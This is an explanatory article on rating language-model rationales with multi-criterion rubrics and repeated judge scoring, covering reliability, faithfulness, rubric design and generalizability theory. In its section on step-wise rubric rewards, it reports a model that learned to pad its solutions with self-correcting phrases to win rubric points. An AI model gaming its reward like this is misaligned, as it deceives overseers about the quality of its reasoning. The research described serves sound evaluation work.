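# Rating LLM-generated rationales with multi-criterion rubrics and repeated scoring

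## Rationales, rubrics and repeated scores: what the terms mean

A rationale is the text that a language model gives as its reasons for an answer or decision. Some models write the rationale before the answer, and others write it afterward. A common way to evaluate rationales is to score them against a rubric, which is a set of criteria with descriptions of what earns each score. Each criterion covers one quality, such as accuracy or completeness, and the description of a score level is called an anchor. People can do the scoring, but other language models, called judges, now do much of it. The word "rater" covers both judges and people.

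A judge may give the same text different scores, so researchers often have it score each text several times. A run is one independent scoring of the same text by the same judge with the same prompt (the written instruction). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this design at the payments company Visa in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*. Five language models wrote rationales about how risky various kinds of merchant are, and the same five models then scored all the rationales from 0 to 10 on five criteria, in ten runs each. This gave an average and a measure of spread for every judge and every set of rationales. People in the field disagree about how much they can learn about a rationale from those two numbers.

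### An invented example

Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide refund requests. The shop's policy allows refunds on unwanted goods for 30 days, and on faulty goods for one year with proof of purchase. A customer asks for a refund on a leaking kettle, 40 days after buying it. The model approves the refund and writes:

> The customer bought the kettle 40 days ago, so the 30-day limit for unwanted goods has passed. But the kettle leaks, and the shop refunds faulty goods for a year. The refund should go ahead.

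The shop scores rationales out of 10, adding up the points for three criteria.

| Criterion | Lower anchors | Middle anchors | Top anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0–4) | 0–1: the decision rests on a false statement | 2–3: there are slips, but they do not change the decision | 4: every statement matches the policy and the facts |
| Completeness (0–3) | 0: the deciding rule is missing | 1: the rule is there, an important condition is missing; 2: the rule is there, a minor condition is missing | 3: the rule and all its conditions are there |
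| Clarity (0–3) | 0: the reader cannot follow the argument | 1–2: the reader has to supply some steps | 3: every step is on the page |

One judge scores the rationale four times, giving totals of 7, 8, 7 and 8. Accuracy gets 4 and clarity gets 2 every time. Completeness varies between 1 and 2 because the rationale leaves out proof of purchase and the anchors do not specify whether that condition is important or minor.

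The mean of the four totals is 30 divided by 4, or 7.5. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, starts from the distance of each score from the mean. Here every distance is 0.5, and its square is 0.25. The four squares add up to 1, and dividing by one less than the number of runs and taking the square root gives

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.25+0.25+0.25+0.25}{4-1}} \approx 0.58$$

Suppose an expert on the shop's policy gives the same rationale a 6. She takes a point off accuracy because "refunds faulty goods for a year" overstates what the policy promises, and she gives it 1 for completeness. Her 6 is the reference score, which is used to check a rater's score. Reference scores can come from experts or from a known correct answer.

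The judge's mean of 7.5 is 1.5 points above the expert's score, and more runs will not close that gap. They only reduce the uncertainty that random spread leaves in the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. That uncertainty is about 0.29 for four runs and would be about 0.05 for a hundred runs in the same pattern.

Severity is a rater's lasting tendency to score lower or higher than others on the same texts. If the judge scored higher than the expert across a large set of rationales, the gap would suggest that they differ in severity. One rationale cannot establish this, because the judge may go wrong only over missing paperwork, or the expert may be unusually strict. The Visa study allows a larger comparison. In it, 26 payments experts scored the models' rationales on the same rubric, and the judges' scores were on average 0.46 points higher,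 according to Wang and colleagues. Lasting errors can also spread from one criterion to another. A rater who enjoys fluent prose may raise the marks for accuracy and completeness as well as clarity. This spread of a general impression into the scores for separate criteria is called halo.

### Reliability and validity

A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is consistent but wrong. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses this example to distinguish reliability from accuracy. The kettle judge has much the same problem if the expert is right.

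Reliability is the share of score variance that would recur if someone repeated the measurement under stated conditions. Variance is the standard deviation squared, about 0.33 for the judge's four runs. Computing reliability requires a set of texts that differ in quality, so the kettle rationale alone is not enough. A variance component is the part of the variance due to one source, such as texts, judges, prompts or runs. In the simplest case, reliability is the component for texts divided by the sum of the components for texts and runs. If the shop's rationales differ widely, with a variance of 4 between their true scores, the judge's reliability is 4 / 4.33, or 0.92. If the rationales are similar, with a variance of 0.5, reliability drops to 0.60, even though the judge's scores vary just as much between runs.

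A configuration is one combination of judge model, prompt wording and sampling settings. Four runs of one configuration don't show how changing it would affect the scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings of language learners' written requests as a teaching example. In that simulation, a typical configuration reached a reliability of .93 across its own runs, but only .74 once other prompts and models counted as sources of error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) explains that testing whether a judge's decisions depend on the wording of its instruction requires varying that wording, because repeated samples at one prompt capture only random variation in the judge's output.

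Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a particular quality. Under the US professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes, both evidence and theory must support the interpretation of a score for its intended use. The same score can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. The kettle rationale's 7.5 might be fair evidence that the text sets out the shop's rules properly, but no evidence about why the model approved the refund.

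Some studies report the two separately. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open-weight models used a five-part rubric to score responses to instructions three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. The study reports "exact consistency", the percentage of responses that received the same score all three times, separately from the models' agreement with human ratings. In the kettle example, a judge that gave 8 every time would be exactly consistent but further from the expert's score than the original judge, whose scores varied.

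### Why the same judge gives different scores

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. If the kettle judge assigns about equal probabilities to "1" and "2" for the completeness score, the score is close to a coin toss. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature 0 the procedure always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable tokens more often. If a judge writes comments before its score, a different word early on can also change everything after it, including the score.

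Some variation often remains even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 engineering article from Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers sent a large open-weight model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When the researchers replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions whose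 results do not depend on group size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

These numerical differences are tiny and usually do not matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several kinds of processor and models, and found a negligible effect on tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but a significant one on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The token for a score on the border between two anchors would fall in that range.

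The size of the variation depends on the judge and the task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs three times each, and all three scores matched for 68.6% of them. The gap between the highest and lowest score was zero for the typical output, but 25 points for one. These results apply only loosely to rationales, because table recognition involves converting a picture of a table into text. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that it used three runs because noise cannot be estimated from a single run.

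Temperature affects the spread of scores far more than their severity, at least for essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited eleven judges that scored student essays. Using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance across repeated scorings, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's average severity by more than 9 points in 1,000. The paper concludes that repeated scoring makes an estimate more precise but does not remove its bias.

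### Figures for agreement

Four statistics recur whenever researchers compare one rater with another, or a judge with itself. All of them need scores for many texts.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none. A judge that always scored 1.5 points above the expert would still have a correlation of 1 with her.

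Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two raters choose the same category than they would by chance. If they agree on 80% of rationales and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of raters, with missing data, and with scales where small disagreements count less than large ones. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) explain in *K-Alpha Calculator* that 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree systematically.

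The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Its "consistency" form ignores a constant gap between raters, while its "absolute agreement" form counts the gap as error. For the judge that always scores 1.5 above the expert, on rationales whose true scores have a variance of 4, the consistency form gives 1 and the absolute agreement form gives 0.78.

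Each of these figures can mislead in its own way, and none of them shows whether raters who agree are right.

### What "a good rationale" may mean

Scoring a rationale also requires some idea of what the score measures. "Good" can mean at least four things here, and a rationale can be good in one sense but poor in another.

A rationale is correct in content if its statements are true and support the answer. The kettle rationale does fairly well on this, apart from the missing proof of purchase. Correctness in this sense depends on the task and the facts. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers models that explain answers about images, warns against confusing a correct rationale with an accurate account of how the model reached its decision.

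Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to its reader, so even a false rationale can be highly plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince a reader of the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reports what produced the model's answer. Suppose the shop's model approves every request in which the customer threatens to leave a bad review, and this customer made that threat. The rationale would be just as accurate about the policy and just as convincing, but it would be unfaithful. One test is to delete the leak and the threat from the customer's message in turn and see which deletion changes the decision. Such tests are indirect because nobody can directly observe a model's decision process. Different tests rely on different assumptions,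 and their results can vary with the task and the model, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

Finally, a rationale may be useful to its reader. Rationales would be useful to a clerk who checks the shop's refunds if the clerk caught more wrong decisions with them than without them, so the natural measure is the clerk's results. A rationale can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that explains itself by highlighting parts of its input. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and so make better decisions, although they would learn nothing from the highlighting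 about how the system works.

The shop's rubric mainly covers correctness, and its clarity criterion probably measures some plausibility too. It has no criterion for faithfulness or usefulness. Adding one would be easy, but it is less clear whether a rater could score it from the text alone. Four views of the practice disagree on this, among other points.

### Four views of the practice

Some researchers believe a capable judge can measure a rationale's quality by applying a detailed rubric repeatedly. Others treat judges as fallible raters, like essay examiners, whose scores mean little until researchers separate severity, halo effects and noise from real differences between the texts. Critics of text rating draw on Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to argue that no score for a rationale's wording can show whether it is faithful or whether it helps anyone.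 Some researchers also regard disagreement between raters as information about the text, the rubric or the raters' standards, and object that averaging the scores discards it.

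## The view that a detailed rubric, scored repeatedly, measures rationale quality

People who build rubric-scoring systems usually have thousands of texts to assess, no answer key that settles which ones are good, and too few experts to read them all. They argue that a rubric helps by replacing one hard question with a list of easy ones. Two careful readers may disagree on "Is this a good rationale?" because they have different qualities in mind, but a capable judge can easily answer "Does it mention that refunds on faulty goods require proof of purchase?" Repeated scoring then averages out the judge's slips. Every point in the total belongs to a named criterion, so anyone who doubts a score can check it against the text.

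LLM judges can do this work about as well as untrained people, and far more cheaply. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared GPT-4.1 with three people without writing expertise in grading school students' argumentative essays. The people's scores differed from experts' scores by about 16% of the scale on average. GPT-4.1, using the same rubric, came about 3 percentage points closer, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Like rationales, argumentative essays give reasons for a conclusion, though the two are not the same.

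### Building a rubric

Designers first decide what the scores are for, because the use determines which qualities matter. Accuracy comes first if the refund shop wants to catch rationales that would mislead customers, while completeness and clarity matter more if it wants rationales that help train new clerks. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for rubric scoring and borrows several design principles from educational testing. One is that criteria should measure the quality itself rather than a stand-in for it. For example, a rubric for helpfulness should check whether the user could complete the task, since a long or formal answer may not help.

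Designers then split each quality into criteria that a judge can score one at a time. "Accurate and well-written" is a poor criterion because nobody can tell which half a low score refers to. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) sets stricter rules for a Meta benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, 528 of which have their own rubrics. Each criterion must cover a single point, overlap with no other criterion, and make sense to a judge who has not seen the reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB" fails the last requirement because it omits the correct value, while "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" passes. Together, the criteria must cover everything in the ideal answer.

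Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that anchors describe things a reader can observe. "Cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" meets that standard, but "demonstrates excellent research" does not, because raters will differ about what counts as excellent. The shop's completeness anchors, which referred to "important" and "minor" conditions, broke this rule. An anchor that named proof of purchase would probably have kept the judge's scores from varying between 1 and 2.

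Weights express how much each criterion matters, and most designers simply choose them. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a weight of 3 to a core need, 2 to a significant issue and 1 to polish. Weights can also be inferred from experts' marks. Rao and Callison-Burch had teaching assistants' total marks for chemistry answers and their yes/no verdicts on each criterion, but no weights, so they used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the totals. The resulting weights were close to whole numbers, and on three of the four exam questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variance in the marks.

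The last step is to test and revise the rubric. Patel and colleagues tested their rubrics with several judge models and rewrote criteria on which the judges repeatedly reported low confidence. This kind of work is labor-intensive, and each problem took about 11 person-hours, including writing the problem and its reference answer.

### From verdicts to a score

The usual way to combine criteria is a weighted sum. In Autorubric, each criterion *i* has a weight *w* and a value *v*, which is 1 if the text meets the criterion, 0 if it does not, and something in between for a partly met criterion on a graded scale. The score is

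$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The denominator includes only the positive weights, so a text that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. Negative weights apply to faults and reduce the total. The software sets any negative result to 0. If a rubric consists only of faults, the score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the weight of the faults the judge finds.

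Suppose the shop replaces its graded rubric with four yes/no criteria and applies them to the kettle rationale.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule that decides the case | 4 | Yes |
| States that the rule requires proof of purchase | 3 | No |
| Presents an argument that a reader can follow | 3 | Yes |
| Promises more than the policy allows | −2 | Yes |

The sum is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, and the positive weights add up to 10, so the score is 0.5. The same text averaged 7.5 out of 10 on the graded rubric. Most of the drop comes from a single omission that now counts twice, once as a missing condition and once as an excessive promise. Overlapping criteria act as hidden weights, which is why Patel and colleagues forbid them.

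Negative criteria are also easy to word backwards. They have to describe a fault, so that "met" means the fault is present, as Autorubric's instructions to the judge state. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had a model write criteria for questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, each with its own physician-written criteria. One of the model's criteria carried −5 points and began "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications", so a response that sensibly avoided such suggestions would lose five points. When Dhole and Agichtein scored physicians' own responses, this kind of model-written rubric gave them an average of −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. Criteria worded backwards may explain part of that gap.

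### One judgment or many

A holistic rubric asks for one score for the whole text, and an analytic rubric asks for a score on each criterion. Autorubric uses an analytic rubric and sends the judge a separate request for each criterion to limit halo effects, where the judgment on one criterion influences the others. Whether the criteria then measure separate things has to be tested. Three judges and six criteria require 18 requests for each text. For criteria with several options, the software shuffles their order because some judges favour options in certain positions. The judge may answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and it must explain its answer in a sentence or two, citing evidence from the text. Users can also supply graded examples. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the judge's explanations are after-the-fact rationalizations and cannot replace human review.

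Without examples, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 yes/no decisions about students' chemistry answers. With five examples, it matched them on 80.7%. An earlier attempt with GPT-4 reached 70.9%, but a much smaller model that other researchers trained specifically for this task reached 86.8%.

The RAND report is the main evidence against splitting a rubric into parts. Dev and colleagues compared a single request containing the whole rubric with a version that a model had broken down into weighted subcriteria. The single request came closer to the experts' scores with all five judges, both on essays and on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The gap was large on HarmBench, where GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with the single rubric and 24% with the subcriteria. When a model made the HarmBench rubric more detailed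 by adding rules, roles and examples, GPT-4.1's error rose to 44%.

These results count against elaborate rubrics in general, but less clearly against good analytic ones. A model had derived the subcriteria, and the researchers had tuned the weights on 85 synthetic examples. The experts had also given each essay a single overall score, which probably favours a judge that does the same. The two methods performed much more similarly on a set of 48 answers about laboratory biology, for which experts had written the list of required points. Scoring one point at a time reduced the error of all three smaller judges, most of all Claude 3.5 Haiku's, from 26% to 16%, but slightly increased the error of the two larger ones. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, and all five judges are now old. One plausible explanation is that scoring points separately helps a judge that cannot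 process a long list at once, and that it helps newer models less.

Rubric designers face a similar choice between graded scales and yes/no checklists. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria of different kinds. The judge matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one step in 85% to 93% of cases. Factual accuracy was the only yes/no criterion and may be easier to judge, so this does not show that checklists are more reliable. The reference labels were also written by a model. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest yes/no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and scales where the gradations are meaningful. For the kettle rationale, a checklist could cover whether it mentions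 proof of purchase, and a scale could rate its clarity.

General rubrics apply to every text, while item-specific rubrics list what a good answer to one question would contain. Dhole and Agichtein asked judges to tell physicians' responses from bad ones using no rubric, five general qualities, 37 criteria shared across many questions, or the physicians' criteria for that question. The item-specific criteria worked best. With the coarser rubrics, good and bad responses often met the same criteria and tied. However, the test favored item-specific rubrics, because the researchers made the bad responses by telling a model to follow the criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. Those responses were likely to sound competent but miss the point, a fault that general criteria are weak at catching. The result still has some bearing on rationales, because a model that writes fluent but irrelevant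 ones would pose the same problem.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts know which details a rubric should check. One HealthBench question comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The physicians' criteria reward advice to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slips out first and to arrange transport with the post's staff. They also deduct points for suggesting manoeuvres she could not perform on herself. The model that wrote criteria without examples produced sensible but generic ones, such as giving clear steps for contacting emergency services. Its rubric would credit many responses that the physicians would mark down.

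Models can easily write criteria for any number of questions, but they leave some criteria out. Fu and colleagues give the example of a request to list and analyse the investment strategies and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A model's rubric gave the most weight to listing all the companies, though a better answer would point out that the task is impractical and propose a narrower one. To find such gaps, they had the model write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They tested the combined rubrics on pairs of responses where the better one was known. With the largest judge, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 64.4% for the best single-role rubric to 74.5%. These were general responses, and nobody knows whether the same five roles would suit rationales.

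Dhole and Agichtein tried to close the gap with retrieval, giving the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions before it wrote its own. By one measure of similarity, the share of the physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria that matched none of theirs fell from 56% to 42%. They call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems harsh, since physicians can overlook things too. The correlation between scores from model-written and physician-written rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55, which is still moderate.

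However, the retrieval-aided rubrics were more repetitive. They often rewarded an action and penalised its absence, the same double counting as in the kettle example. Fu and colleagues deliberately accept some overlap and delete only word-for-word duplicates, on the grounds that a point raised by several roles is probably important. That may be true, but a repeated point then counts for more than its stated weight.

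A model can write much more specific criteria if it knows the right answer. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had GPT-5 solve each of about 16,000 mathematics problems several times. They sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right, then showed GPT-5 both groups and the correct answer and asked for criteria that separated the groups. Another model judged 98% of a large sample of these criteria valid. Two of the authors checked 100 of them and agreed with that model on 92. The method needs problems with known answers, so it can't be used for many of the decisions people want rationales for.

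### Why repeat the scoring

People who hold this view repeat the scoring partly to get a steadier score. The spread across runs can also show which criterion needs work, as it did for completeness in the kettle example. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for their ten runs, which allowed the scores to vary.

The idea goes back at least to G-Eval, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the judge first writes its own list of evaluation steps for a quality such as coherence. It then scores the text from 1 to 5, and the method takes account of the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score. The final score is the expected value:

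$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s)$$

Here *p(s)* is the probability of score *s*, rescaled so that the five probabilities add to 1. When the probabilities are unavailable, the average of many sampled scores estimates the same quantity. If the kettle judge gives "1" and "2" equal probability for completeness, the expected value is 1.5. Adding the 4 for accuracy and the 2 for clarity gives 7.5, the mean of the four runs.

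When G-Eval was introduced, judges tended to give most texts the same whole number, often 3 out of 5, which produced many ties. G-Eval addressed this by using expected values, which separate a text that almost earned a 4 from one that barely avoided a 2. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, expected values also matched human judgments better than scores from a plain prompt. They still miss some of the variation that repeated runs capture, because the probabilities depend on any comments the judge wrote first, and a new run might produce different comments.

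Later researchers kept different parts of G-Eval's method. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of models that behave badly after narrow training, uses the expected score on a scale from 0 to 100. If the judge gives 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, the response gets 34. Patel and colleagues instead have the judge report its confidence for each criterion, and multiply the criterion's score by that confidence. This mixes how well a criterion is met with how sure the judge is, so a fully met criterion gets only half its credit if the judge is 50% confident. Autorubric keeps G-Eval's explicit instructions but replaces its fine-grained scores with a few clearly described options.

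In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, scoring repeatedly with the same judge did little to improve accuracy. On the chatbot conversations, combining three or five scorings by Gemini 3 Flash raised its agreement with the reference labels by at most 1.1 percentage points. For a small GPT model, agreement fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A weak Llama model gained up to 5.4 points but remained close to chance level. The researchers ran each setup only once, so some of these changes may be luck. Agreement varied much more between judges, from 19% to 60% across the three models. The researchers also warn that consistency does not establish validity.

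### Rubrics for reasoning steps

Xie and colleagues offer the most direct support for this view, because they studied rationales that a model wrote before its answers. They aimed to train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and a reward strengthens the better ones. Usually the reward depends on the final answer or on one rubric score for the whole text, and either can reward bad reasoning. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, a judge model rated 18.2% of the steps as wrong in solutions with a correct answer, and 49.9% as right in solutions with a wrong answer.

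Xie and colleagues therefore had the judge link each criterion to the step it concerned. Their rubrics list steps that a good solution should include, bonuses for especially good ideas, and known mistakes, which carry negative weights. Each step then earns its own reward, which the researchers add to the reward for the final answer.

In a stability test, the judge scored ten fixed reasoning traces ten times each. Its repeated verdicts on whether a trace met a criterion agreed at a rate of 0.983. In a larger check of 100 traces with 664 criteria, the judge agreed with two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of the criteria (kappa 0.76). Rubric scores were also related to whether the final answer was correct.

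| Kind of criterion | Share met, correct answers | Share met, incorrect answers | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended steps | 74.2% | 24.7% | 0.62 |
| Known mistakes | 2.5% | 24.2% | −0.31 |
| Bonuses | 12.5% | 0% | 0.28 |

This is the pattern one would hope for, but the sample is small. Ten traces with an average of six or seven criteria each give fewer than 70 verdicts to repeat, all on mathematics. Yes/no verdicts about specific calculations are also among the easiest to score consistently, and scores for "practical usefulness" could vary more.

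The correlations partly follow from how the researchers built the rubrics. GPT-5 had the correct answer when it wrote the criteria, and some recommended steps include it. In one published example, the last recommended step ends with "giving m+n=37", which is the answer to the problem. A solution with a different answer could not meet that criterion, however good the rest of its reasoning was. The correlation of 0.62 would be more convincing if the researchers had left out every criterion that mentions the answer.

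Training a model on rubric scores is a more independent test of them. If the scores were mostly noise, rewarding them should not make a model better at mathematics. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3% on six mathematics benchmarks after standard training that rewarded correct answers. It averaged 69.0% when training used a single rubric score for the whole solution, and 72.5% when training used step-by-step scores. So the scores carried useful information about reasoning, at least for problems with right answers.

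The same experiment showed how a model can exploit a rubric. On a set of competition problems, the original model averaged 0.9 self-correcting phrases per solution. After training on whole-solution rubric scores, it averaged 25.4, and nearly half of its solutions repeatedly went over the same reasoning. Of those solutions, 24% were correct, compared with 53% of the others. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to display effort because the rubric rewarded it. Step-by-step rewards reduced the average to 14.8. A rubric that measures quality well in ordinary rationales may therefore measure it less well once a model has trained on the scores.

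### A rubric tested on people first

The Revised-IDEA scale, or R-IDEA, is a medical rubric for written reasoning that predates its use on language models. It gives a physician's notes on a case up to 10 points, based on the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the reasons for considering the alternatives. Medical teachers used it to assess trainees' notes, and Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, used language models to assess notes of this kind at two institutions. The scale appeals to holders of this view because it wasn't designed to favor language models and because physicians' scores provide a standard of comparison.

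*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024) applied the rubric to the written reasoning of OpenAI's o1-preview on 20 simulated patient cases from a teaching programme. Two physicians scored the responses and agreed on 79 of 80, for a kappa of 0.89. The model received a perfect score on 78 of 80. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had received a perfect score on 47 of 80, experienced physicians on 28 and trainees on 16.

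o1-preview nearly always got full marks on this scale, so the scale cannot distinguish it from a better model. The same study also counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared in the responses. o1-preview was not significantly better at this than GPT-4 or either group of physicians, although it wrote up its reasoning far more completely. Busy physicians may also leave out steps they regard as obvious, which lowers their scores.

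Researchers have continued to use R-IDEA. In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, trainee rheumatologists had a median score of 7.0, GPT-4 scored 7.5, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training scored 8.5. Each version of GPT-4 gave only ten responses. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* describes a growing use of such rubrics but argues that they do not directly measure how well the facts of a case fit a diagnosis. In *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) proposed a 13-part scale for language models, anchored in observable behaviour. In September 2026, they published their plan for validating it.

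## The view that judges are raters whose errors must be separated

Two examiners can rank essays in the same order even if one marks every essay ten points lower. An examiner may also become stricter or more lenient over several weeks. Researchers in educational measurement have studied such habits in human examiners for about a century, and some now study language models in the same way.

People who hold this view think rubric designers trust repeated scoring too much. Averaging more runs doesn't remove a judge's severity or its bias toward a certain style, so both look like part of the rationale's quality.

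Suppose that every judge and prompt the refund shop would accept had scored all its rationales, and that the scores averaged 6.0. The kettle rationale averaged 6.4, slightly better than usual. The shop's own judge scores every rationale 0.8 higher than the average judge does, and it adds another 0.3 for this one. The mean of its four runs is therefore 6.0 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 7.5. Someone who has only those four runs cannot tell this case from one in which the rationale deserves 7.5 and the judge adds nothing. To find the 0.8, the shop needs other judges to score the same rationales. It needs their scores for many rationales to find the 0.3, which is the difference between the judge's gap on this rationale and its usual gap.

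A statistic computed from one judge's verdicts cannot make up for the lack of other judges. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The answers were artificial, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a point that was missing. Zhu then computed KR-20, a common reliability coefficient for yes/no items, which needs only one judge and no answer key. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so treating it as the judge's reliability would give this judge about the same rating as one that never erred. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

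### Generalizability theory

The usual tool for separating these effects is generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. A researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as rationales, and then lists the conditions that could reasonably have been different. For language models, Kishore lists prompts, models and runs. A rewording that adds a criterion doesn't count as another acceptable prompt, because it measures something else.

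In the full design, every model scores every text with every prompt, several times over. The theory then treats each score as a sum:

$$X_{pqmr} = \mu + a_p + a_m + a_q + b_{pm} + b_{pq} + b_{qm} + c_{pqm} + e_r$$

Here *X* is the score that text *p* gets from model *m* with prompt *q* in run *r*, and μ is the average of all scores. The term with *p* alone is how far the text's average is above or below μ, which was 0.4 for the kettle rationale. The terms with *q* alone and *m* alone are the severity of the prompt and of the model. The term with *p* and *m* is how much higher or lower the model scores that particular text, beyond its usual severity, like the extra 0.3 in the example. The term with *p* and *q* is the same for the prompt. The term with *q* and *m* covers prompts that are stricter with some models than with others, and the term with *p*, *q* and *m* covers effects specific to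 one combination of text, prompt and model. The last term is what is left over in a single run.

Each term has its own variance component. How much a component matters depends on the use of the scores. Suppose the shop wants to find its ten worst rationales. A strict judge lowers all of them equally, so severity does no harm, and only the terms that affect some texts more than others can change the order. The variance of the error in a ranking, called relative error, is therefore

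$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

where the *n*'s are the numbers of prompts, models and runs that the shop averages over. The number of runs appears only under the last term. A thousand runs would make that term vanish and leave the other three as they were.

If the shop instead sends back every rationale that scores below 6, severity matters a great deal, because a strict judge would send back more. Absolute error adds the severity terms:

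$$\sigma^2_{\text{abs}} = \sigma^2_{\text{rel}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{q}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{qm}}{n_q n_m}$$

The generalizability coefficient, which is the reliability of a ranking, is the variance between texts divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error. The dependability coefficient uses absolute error instead.

### A worked example with simulated ratings

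Kishore's simulated requests are 120 short messages in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three models score each message from 0 to 5 for appropriateness, with four wordings of the same rubric and five runs of each combination. That makes 7,200 scores, with these estimated components:

| Source of variance | Component |
|---|---|
| Differences between messages | 1.089 |
| Severity of prompts | 0.053 |
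| Severity of models | 0.077 |
| Prompts favor different messages | 0.052 |
| Models favor different messages | 0.154 |
| Severity of prompts differs by model | 0.009 |
| Message, prompt and model in combination | 0.072 |
| Runs, and anything unexplained | 0.108 |

These components account for the gap between the two reliability figures in Kishore's simulation. The .93 is Krippendorff's alpha across five runs of a typical configuration. The .74 is the reliability of a ranking from a single run of one configuration:

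$$\frac{1.089}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} \approx 0.74$$

The two figures differ because they count different things as error. When the prompt and model never change, their effects on the scores of particular messages recur in every run and look like real differences between the messages. Moving those three components to the numerator gives 1.367 / 1.475, or .93.

The same formula predicts what other designs would achieve.

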